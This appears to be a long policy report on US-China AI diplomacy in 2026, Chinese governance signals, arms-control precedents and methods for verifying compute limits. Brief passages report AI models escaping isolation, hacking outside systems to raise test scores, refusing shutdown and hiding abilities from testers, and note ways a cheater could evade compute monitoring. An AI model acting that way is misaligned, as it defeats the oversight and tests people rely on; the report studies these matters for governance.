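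Other coverage was patriotic. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control and about Hugging Face turning to China for help. Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", although Hugging Face seems to have used it mostly to investigate the attack afterwards. ChinaTalk cautioned that nationalist content is popular in China, so the tone does not necessarily reflect orders from Beijing.

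Chinese security experts mainly recommended better defences. A researcher at an institute under the industry ministry wanted AI systems that could detect and isolate hostile agents at machine speed. A co-founder of Qihoo 360, a large security company, called for hard limits on agents' running time, computing power and permissions, and for more rigorous disclosure of AI incidents. Better disclosure would help the new US-China incident channel, but none of these measures would limit how fast a country trains stronger models.

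### State television's two conditions

On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV, published "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The channel, which often signals official thinking, set two conditions in the essay for AI talks with the United States.

The first condition was that the two sides distinguish genuine threats from mere technological competition. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a further demand that all participants draw this line "jointly". The essay complained that Washington treats Chinese models as threats because they are cheap and open. Translators disagree about whether the essay refers to "security threats" or "safety threats", because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. American officials who read "security" may prepare for the talks by focusing on hackers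 and weapons, and leave out models that disobey their developers.

The other condition was that the United States first prove that its rules bind its own companies. According to the essay, Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic before asking China to restrict releases and disclose risks. It should also make these companies submit to outside audits and publish the rules of their "identification mechanisms", apparently the methods they use to detect users in China.

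The Center for American Progress considers this condition mostly met. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That assessment is generous, because the audits are more than a year away and the federal government was still keeping its rules for releasing models secret in September.

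Beijing did not insist on either condition before meeting. He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent three weeks later, when the two governments had not agreed on a definition of a threat and the American rules were still secret. Bloomberg reported that the conditions applied to "substantive" discussions, so China may have seen the September meeting as preliminary. The conditions may also have been an opening bid. In either case, a sender should wait to see what a government does before treating its published terms as final.

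Chinese officials were just as hostile to Amodei's September essay on pacing. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026), and the foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). The ministries objected to Amodei himself and to his request that Washington keep advanced chips from China. Neither disputed, in these remarks, that AI could escape human control.

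These attacks also changed the context in which Chinese readers encounter Western warnings. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examined 61 Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI, including an earlier one by Amodei. About 85% described the arguments neutrally, and only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was a central theme of all four essays. One financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The study concluded in May that Beijing had no coherent official line on such ideas, but by September state media had begun to present one, at least about Anthropic.

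### What Beijing has put into policy

Xi gave the clearest high-level warning at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, when he called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also wanted laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control. But in the same speech, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), he urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open-source AI. The day before, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that briefly led a popular coding ranking.

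*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this speech and more than a dozen other encouraging statements. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the UN compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to press a stop button. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition" between countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American nonprofit that published the paper, wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, so it has reason to look for willing partners.

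Almost everything on MIRI's list is a speech or a document, and a government that planned to race to build advanced AI could have produced most of it. But the statements have become more specific, which is harder to explain as politeness. On 14 September 2026, TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework (*人工智能安全治理框架 3.0*). The framework says that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement and may exceed people's ability to predict and control it. It lists models that refuse to shut down or that hide their abilities from testers, and describes models that broke out of isolation and hacked real outside systems to raise their test scores.

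That last description closely matches the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had described in a Chinese-language report 19 days earlier. This match is the best available sign that evidence from an American accident reached the people who write Chinese policy. But the drafters also called innovation and development the "first priority" and listed other countries' export controls among the risks to AI.

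American evidence probably sped up a change that was already under way. TC260's previous framework had already responded to the global spread of open-source models, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank still ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. In February 2026, two months before Mythos, a testing institute under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, AI Safety in China reported. The following month, China's Five-Year Plan included AI safety for the first time. These plans shape budgets and officials' incentives for years, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), so money and staff for AI safety may follow.

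Binding measures are scarcer. In a state television interview that appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a law professor explained that the new framework is guidance, although regulators can use it as a yardstick. In July Reuters reported that Beijing was considering restrictions on models with advanced capabilities, possibly including their open-weight release. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* inferred that Chinese companies would soon stop releasing their best models openly. In September the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. AI Safety in China (2026) covered the release alongside a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control. A staged release is a stronger sign than a speech, but a company might choose one for commercial reasons.

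Kyle Chan of Brookings doubts that any of this will lead to serious action until Beijing sees AI safety as a domestic problem. He compares it to climate policy a decade ago, according to ChinaTalk. The comparison is plausible, since smog in Chinese cities did more than foreign appeals to make officials care about coal. Chan's view also fits the evidence better than MIRI's, because China has given many of the signs that require little sacrifice but few of those that require a lot. Still, MIRI's list shows that a Chinese leader who wanted to act could cite existing policy without having to reverse course.

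The first domestic AI problem to alarm Beijing may be a threat to political security rather than loss of control. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes an essay on AI risks that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published in September. Chen began with political security, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and more home-grown technology. Meanwhile, the government wants the use of AI agents and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee, who works at an American think tank focused on technological competition, concludes that China is debating how to combine control with speed, and that the officials and scientists who worry about frontier risks have much less power than the security and industrial ministries.

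A sender can also misread the calm of public debate in China. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. But Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that censorship and the suppression of independent groups explain much of this calm, and that Beijing's idea of "AI safety" includes the security of the regime. Chinese leaders therefore face little public pressure to slow down, but if they decided to, they would also face less open opposition than an American president would.

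### The American record

Trump has mostly withheld even verbal support for restraining AI. On 22 September he told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these remarks with Bessent's proposal that same week for an incident channel. Lee notes that Trump also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China.

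A president's words matter even when they prove little, because other officials take them as permission to act. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi could "create political space" without a formal agreement by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Trump has given his negotiators less political space than Xi has given his.

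The American government's actions are more impressive. A speaker in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* recalls that as late as March 2026 the administration would have thought it absurd to hold back an American model for safety. After Mythos, the administration did hold back American models for that reason. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The Center for American Progress says that the administration's controls took Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a limited release of GPT-5.6.

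These delays rank above anything China has done on the table's scale, but Beijing has reasons to discount them. The limits restrict who may use a model, while the companies can keep training stronger ones. The June order also targeted foreigners, so to Beijing it looks more like the chip controls than like restraint.

Washington loses much of what remains of the signal by keeping its rules secret, because Chinese officials can't verify them. The Center for American Progress points out that Washington in practice restricts its own companies' releases more than Chinese ones, because it exempts Chinese open-weight models from its review. If Chinese officials could verify this, it would partly meet Chinese state television's demand that American rules bind American companies.

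American developers have accepted some outside checks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers continuing access to the company's systems. No leading American company has offered Chinese testers anything similar. China has not invited foreign testers either, and Lee reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, evaluates its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. However, many of China's best models are open-weight, so American and British officials can download and test them without asking Beijing, whereas Chinese officials can't do this with closed American models.

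Chinese commentators look for these signs too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause training whenever a model reached certain danger thresholds. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) found that some Chinese commentators took this, along with the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, as proof that an American company's ethics give way when the state has other priorities. These commentators had an interest in saying so, but Anthropic did withdraw its promise, and a foreign government would be foolish to ignore that when the same company proposes pacing seven months later.

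Many American officials distrust the companies for a different reason, suspecting them of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Roytburg observes that a few rich companies could most easily meet the extensive testing and verification requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed. At the UN Security Council in September, the chief executive of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, argued that concentrated control of AI is a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. The industry has also damaged its own case, because officials it convinced that America must win an AI race now hear from it that everyone should slow down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from January 2025 in which the head of Scale AI, a data company, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

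A company can profit from a rule that is also necessary. A sceptic can test whether the company's support is merely self-interested by asking whether it also supports versions of the rule that would hurt it, such as limits on models it uses only internally. Amodei's call for evaluators inside the laboratories passes that test better than a call for licensing that mainly burdens newcomers would.

### How each government cites the other

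Bessent claims that the United States can't pause because China won't, but he doesn't deny the danger. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that he had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Trump goes further and argues that any American regulation would help China overtake the United States.

According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts say that if the United States truly feared frontier AI, it would govern its own companies first and stop racing ahead. Some also think the United States tends to seek negotiations when its technological lead is small. On this view, an American offer to talk is a sign of weakness, and China would be unwise to slow down just as it catches up.

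The American and Chinese arguments are both conditional, which makes them more hopeful than outright refusals. Each government says it can't restrain AI because the other won't, which implies that it might if the other did, so together they face an assurance problem.

These objections could also be excuses, since a government that wanted to race anyway could cite its rival's behaviour as a reason. One way to tell is whether it tries to find out what the rival would do. If Bessent's only objection is that China won't pause, he should want to ask Chinese officials under what conditions they would, and to support research on checking their answer. A Chinese official who objects only to America's head start should be able to say which American limits would be enough. Neither government has publicly asked or answered such a question. Trump instead wrote that leaving AI alone was "China's position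 also", hours before Xi stood beside him and called for human control.

### Why warnings look like containment

Many Chinese officials and scholars believe that the United States wants to stop their country from growing strong enough to be an equal. Export controls on chips are their main evidence. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), several people at the July conference in Shanghai said that tariffs now bothered them less than chip controls and trade blacklists. The goodwill gesture they most often requested was removing Chinese companies from the blacklists. Some also argued that a shortage of computing power can make Chinese AI less safe. That may be true, but the Asia Society also found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of legal compliance, so they might not use extra chips for it.

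A Fudan University scholar describes how American technology controls kept growing. The Biden administration promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few critical technologies, but then also restricted chip-making equipment, software and advanced memory. The scholar thinks Trump has moved from denying China particular technologies to contesting control of the whole global AI industry. A Chinese reader who accepts this history would expect a limit on dangerous AI to expand in the same way.

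Anthropic's own publications make the suspicion easy to sustain. Its *2028*, published in May 2026, called it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. In one of the paper's two scenarios, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and writes most of the world's AI rules. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in Science and Technology Daily, objected that the company was urging Washington to slow China's AI down instead of arguing for dialogue. Four months after *2028* was published, Anthropic's chief executive proposed pacing AI development.

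Disputes about copying and software security add to the mistrust. After the release of Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. China's industry ministry, in turn, said that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent, and Alibaba banned Claude internally. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, fears a cycle of retaliation that could undermine the AI talks. If officials call copied answers and suspicious software "AI security threats", a warning about a model escaping its developers also becomes easier to dismiss as a trade complaint.

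Chinese companies win users abroad by releasing free open-weight models, so an American warning about open weights is also an attack on China's most successful AI export. American policy looks inconsistent too, because Bessent said in September that the United States needs more open models of its own to compete. But China's TC260 framework also acknowledges that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and that developers can't repair every copy. It criticises closed models as well, whose safeguards outsiders can't easily inspect.

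The best reply to the charge of containment is that the United States can want to stay ahead and also fear losing control of AI. Amodei says openly that he wants both chip controls and cooperation. An ulterior motive is a reason to check a warning, but it doesn't make the warning false. At least one prominent Chinese scholar seems to take the danger seriously while also questioning the motives of those who warn of it. In April 2025 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for the two countries to address AI's "existential risks" together. In September 2026 the state-run *Global Times* quoted her pointing out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

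*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) recommends keeping safety talks separate from economic competition, so that neither side uses a catastrophic risk as leverage. Separating them would help with incident alerts and test methods, but it would be much harder for a restraint agreement, because chips determine how fast each country can train new models and because Bessent and He Lifeng handle both trade and AI.

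A sender can be more persuasive by making requests that would burden it at least as much as its rival. If American officials present the Hugging Face attack and then ask for limits on open-weight models, Chinese officials will see an attempt to contain China, since the attack involved an unreleased American model. If the American officials instead ask for rules on testing unreleased models inside companies, their request follows from the evidence and the burden falls heavily on American companies, which have the most advanced unreleased models.

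### Other governments

No government besides those of the United States and China can stop the race to build advanced AI, but several others affect how those two see the evidence of danger. Britain has the most technical influence, because its AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release and publishes much of what it finds. Its figures on the models' hacking skill have shaped the debate in both countries. China may discount them because Britain is an American ally and relies on American companies for access to models.

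The European Union has more legal power. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and allows the European Commission to fine violators from August 2026. American and Chinese companies have to comply if they want European customers. The law does not limit how fast they develop AI, and it gives the EU much less power over models they use only in their own laboratories.

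India has put access and growth first. Its national AI guidelines, published in November 2025, include the principle "innovation over restraint", and India called the global summit it hosted in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. India has a large market and considerable standing among developing countries, so its opposition could make a restraint agreement look like a deal between two powers that disadvantages everyone else.

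Pakistan made that objection at the Security Council in September. Its foreign minister called for keeping human control over AI, but Pakistan also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. The organization lets China claim wide support for its own definition of AI safety. Members that fear being shut out of AI may also make it harder for China to accept limits on open models, because those models are much of what China offers them.

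Singapore has tried to make itself useful to both the United States and China. In July 2026 it published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in which an international group of researchers set out what scientists should study next, including how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. A small state can host scientists from both countries without appearing to seek an advantage for itself, though it can't make either government adopt these priorities. The Center for American Progress wants other countries to maintain such contacts if Washington or Beijing refuses to engage, so that the two governments can return to them after a change of leader or a serious accident.

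## Turning shared concern into limits that can be verified

Two governments that agree AI is dangerous may still each hope that the other will slow down alone. Inspections can remove that temptation, even in a prisoner's dilemma, where evidence of danger achieves little by itself. In the two-government example at p = 0.1, each government gets 50 if both show restraint, 70 if it races alone, and 4 if both race. Suppose both promise restraint, and inspectors have a probability d of catching a government that secretly races, soon enough for its rival to start racing too. The cheating government gets 4 if it is caught and 70 if it isn't, an average of 70 − 66d. It therefore gains by cheating only if d is below about 30%.

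Evidence of danger lowers the share of violations that inspectors must catch to deter a government from cheating. If the government puts the risk at 1% (p = 0.01), they would have to catch 78%. A briefing that raises its estimate to 10% could make a much less intrusive inspection system sufficient, which matters because inspections carry dangers of their own.

### Transparency and security

Governments have rarely agreed to limit their weapons, although both sides would usually save money by doing so. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that each side's fear of the other cheating only partly explains this, because a government could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Governments don't allow this because inspectors who come to count missiles may also learn how to destroy them.

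In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. A deal needs enough transparency to deter cheating. It must also leave the inspected state secure, so the monitoring state must gain more by keeping the deal than by exploiting what its inspectors learn. Sometimes no level of transparency meets both conditions, and both states keep arming even though they would prefer to stop. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and neither side would have to trust the other.

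The history they examined mostly fits this model. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted the inspections that broader limits would have required, because they might have exposed its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements, including the 1963 test ban and the 1972 missile-defence treaty, covered arms that each superpower could monitor from outside.

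Like warships, the largest AI data centres are visible from space, but a photograph doesn't show what the chips inside are computing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or help design a weapon, so inspectors have to look closely inside buildings that may hold trained models, customers' data and military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a further difficulty with technologies that have both civilian and military uses: governments want to curb military competition without losing the civilian benefits.

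### The Baruch Plan

Governments recognised the danger of atomic weapons quickly. In January 1946, less than six months after the destruction of Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create a commission to plan the elimination of atomic weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had proposed the commission together.

American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had concluded that inspections alone would fail, because a plant that made fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs. They wanted an international authority to control uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Inspectors would not have to judge what a country's plant was for, because any dangerous plant run by a country would break the rules. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the UN in June. He added a rule that no country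 could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries destroying their bombs first and discussing controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto and objected to foreign inspectors moving freely through its territory. The commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

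Neither government is likely to have wanted a deal the other could have accepted. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Americans exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll while the UN was discussing the plan. The order of the steps would have been a problem even for more willing governments. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. If the system had then collapsed, only the United States would have had the bomb. China would face a similar risk if it admitted AI inspectors while American companies kept the strongest models.

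### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1972 governments banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons in a treaty with no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Governments accepted this weak arrangement partly because many thought the weapons had little military value. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969 without asking for anything in return.

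The Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, responded by enlarging its secret programme. It built a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989.

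Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who also defected, later recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too. The treaty gave neither side a way to correct such a belief. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the Americans thought the system offered too little transparency and too little security. Limits on AI research could meet the same objection, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building.

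### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the IAEA. In exchange, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the treaty together, since neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, credits cooperation between the superpowers with sustaining the system.

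At first the inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They did not know that Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let them go almost everywhere. Even then, Iraq concealed parts of it until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

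The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which a country declares more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit places it has not declared at short notice. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but it remains voluntary. The agency now combines material accounting, visits, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

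Iraq also shows how inspections can endanger the country being inspected. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive visits, because it feared the United States would use those visits to overthrow Saddam. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that the weapons existed.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, treats the IAEA's methods as possible models for AI. Inspectors could account for chips as they do for uranium, but AI has no equivalent of environmental sampling, which can find uranium particles that have been on a wall for years. A chip keeps no lasting trace of a finished calculation, so an AI inspector needs evidence recorded while the chips were running.

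### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, which includes the full text of a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through an executive council. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely.

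The draft limits training by counting arithmetic operations. Coalition members would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The ban is strict enough that it would have blocked the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

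Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its top speed, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

Coalition governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and spies, and would track new ones from the factory. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

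A violator would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt its project. These threats might work against a smaller country, but sabotaging an American or Chinese data centre could start a war. If either of those two countries cheated, the main penalty would be that the other resumed its own programme.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create powers that governments could abuse. They consider these drawbacks preferable to even a 10% chance of human extinction. They also recognise that the political will for a halt does not exist, and suggest building towards one in stages.

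Part of the plan may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone trained a model that could automate much of AI research, because once such a model existed, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. AI agents now do a large share of that research. A halt agreed today would probably have to limit the use of these agents too, which would require inspectors to see much more of what companies do.

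### How inspectors could check a training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They must confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing. For the first task, American inspectors might have to check that a Chinese company's training run is the permitted one it declared.

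The company first declares its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. During training, the company saves its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model. It keeps these files but gives the inspectors a "cryptographic commitment" to each one, a short string of characters computed from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different string, and nobody can work out the file from the string, so the company commits to one account of the training run without revealing it.

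Devices attached to the cables between chips record the traffic, and sensors measure how much power the chips use. These records can expose work that the company left out of its account.

The inspectors then choose parts of the training run at random. The company sends the files for those parts to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together. Computers there check that the files match the strings, then repeat the training from one snapshot to check that it leads to the next. The inspectors learn only whether the account was true. If the company had falsified 1% of the parts, repeating 300 of them would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one false part.

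Finally, the inspectors add up the chips' time. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or 8% of the month's total. Inspectors who could account for 95% of the chips' time could therefore rule out a banned run that month. To rule out one spread over a year, they would have to account for more than 99%. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²² operations, MIRI's lower threshold, they would have to account for more than 99.92% even within a single month.

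*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) presents the neutral data centre as a way to ease the conflict between transparency and security, because it would take in private files and release only test results. But nobody has built one, and each government would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. Inspectors can't examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The monitoring devices are easier to trust, because the two countries could make them together using older, simpler manufacturing methods.

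Inspectors could also prevent a large training run instead of reconstructing it afterwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to its users, but not the far larger amounts of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

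The table shows how ready the main methods are, based on estimates by Baker, Harack, Scher and their colleagues.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | How many chips a site holds and whether any leave | Possible now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation, if someone talks | Possible now, but of uncertain reliability |
| Slow outside connections | That a group of chips can't join a large training run | Minor changes to existing equipment |
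| Network and power monitors | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Several months at best; probably a few years for a complete system |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | The same, with the option of blocking forbidden work | Under two years to design and test, plus installation |
| New security features inside chips | The most detailed record | Several years |

The shorter estimates assume a serious effort, but so far the effort has been small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two pilot projects. Amodo is building a system to record and repeat computations on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment and publish the results, including failures. Both companies would profit from a verification agreement, but independent attacks are the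 right way to find out whether the equipment works. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic into and out of a cluster of chips, but offers only a schematic design.

AI could help engineers build these systems faster than the table's estimates, but it could also help a cheating government defeat them. The models that broke into the British institute's hardened network in 2026 are much better at hacking than any that existed when researchers made those estimates, and a neutral data centre holding both countries' secrets would be a very attractive target.

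### What weakens a limit on computing power

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Some advances are also sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for about two years' worth of progress, according to the same research.

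Smaller sites are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds fell. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants such agreements, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. The table combines their findings on visibility with the time each site would need for a run of 10²⁴ operations at the speed assumed earlier.

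| Size of site in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 3 weeks | Has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 2 days | Usually visible by satellite, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | Difficult to hide |

In one test, an image-recognition program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, although Koopmanschap and Barten found no public evidence of how much. A site too small for satellites to detect could break MIRI's upper limit on training compute in less than a month. A model trained there would be far weaker than today's best, so one violation might not matter much, but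 the danger would grow as training became more efficient.

Tracking new chips is easier because few companies can make them. One Dutch company supplies the most advanced chip-printing machines, and three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory. But the world already has about 20 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of them would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of public information. China is also building its own supply chain in response to American export controls. That makes it less dependent on factories the United States can watch, so an agreement would need inspectors inside Chinese chip plants.

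Limits on research are the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors examine large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be a sign of forbidden research. This could catch a developer that made a discovery on a few secret chips and then used it in a monitored data centre, but not one that did both in secret. MIRI's plan to interview researchers has also become less useful because AI agents now do more of the research, so a violation needs fewer people who might talk.

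### A modest package and a halt compared

The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to pursue five results: the incident channel, a shared definition of a threat, open control research, a working group on pacing, and a joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control. None of these requires such verification. The table compares them with a halt.

| Step | Evidence needed | Trust needed | Enforcement needed |
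|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Accidents that could cross borders | Confidence that a warning is honest | None |
| Shared definition of a threat | A few cases that both sides find alarming | Little | None |
| Working group | Reason to think pacing may become necessary | Little | None |
| Open control research | Proof that a rival's uncontrolled model endangers everyone | Some, since either side could hold work back | None |
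| Presidents' statement | Enough to convince two leaders | Little | None |
| Halt | Strong evidence that control is falling behind capability | Little if inspections work, a great deal if they don't | Inspections, chip tracking and a credible response to cheating |

By December 2026 the governments had announced only one of the five, the channel. Even the full package would not slow anyone down. Its main value would be the working group. The Center for American Progress wanted the group to include scientists and AI companies as well as officials. It could examine China's idea of joint testing and prepare the inspections that a stronger agreement would need.

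The Cold War offers a model for that preparation. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Two years later, their governments ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. The United States and China could each choose one data centre that does no military work and let the other's engineers install monitoring devices there. Neither would have to accept a limit first, and both would learn whether the equipment worked and what secrets it exposed.

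Governments could also limit the size of new data centres, which each country could check by satellite. Like the limits on warships between the world wars, this ceiling could be checked without sending inspectors. It could slow the largest projects while engineers developed better ways to verify limits, but it would not stop progress, since developers can spread training across several sites and install better chips. Governments would also disagree about where to set the ceiling, because the largest data centres are American.

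### China's fear of being frozen in second place

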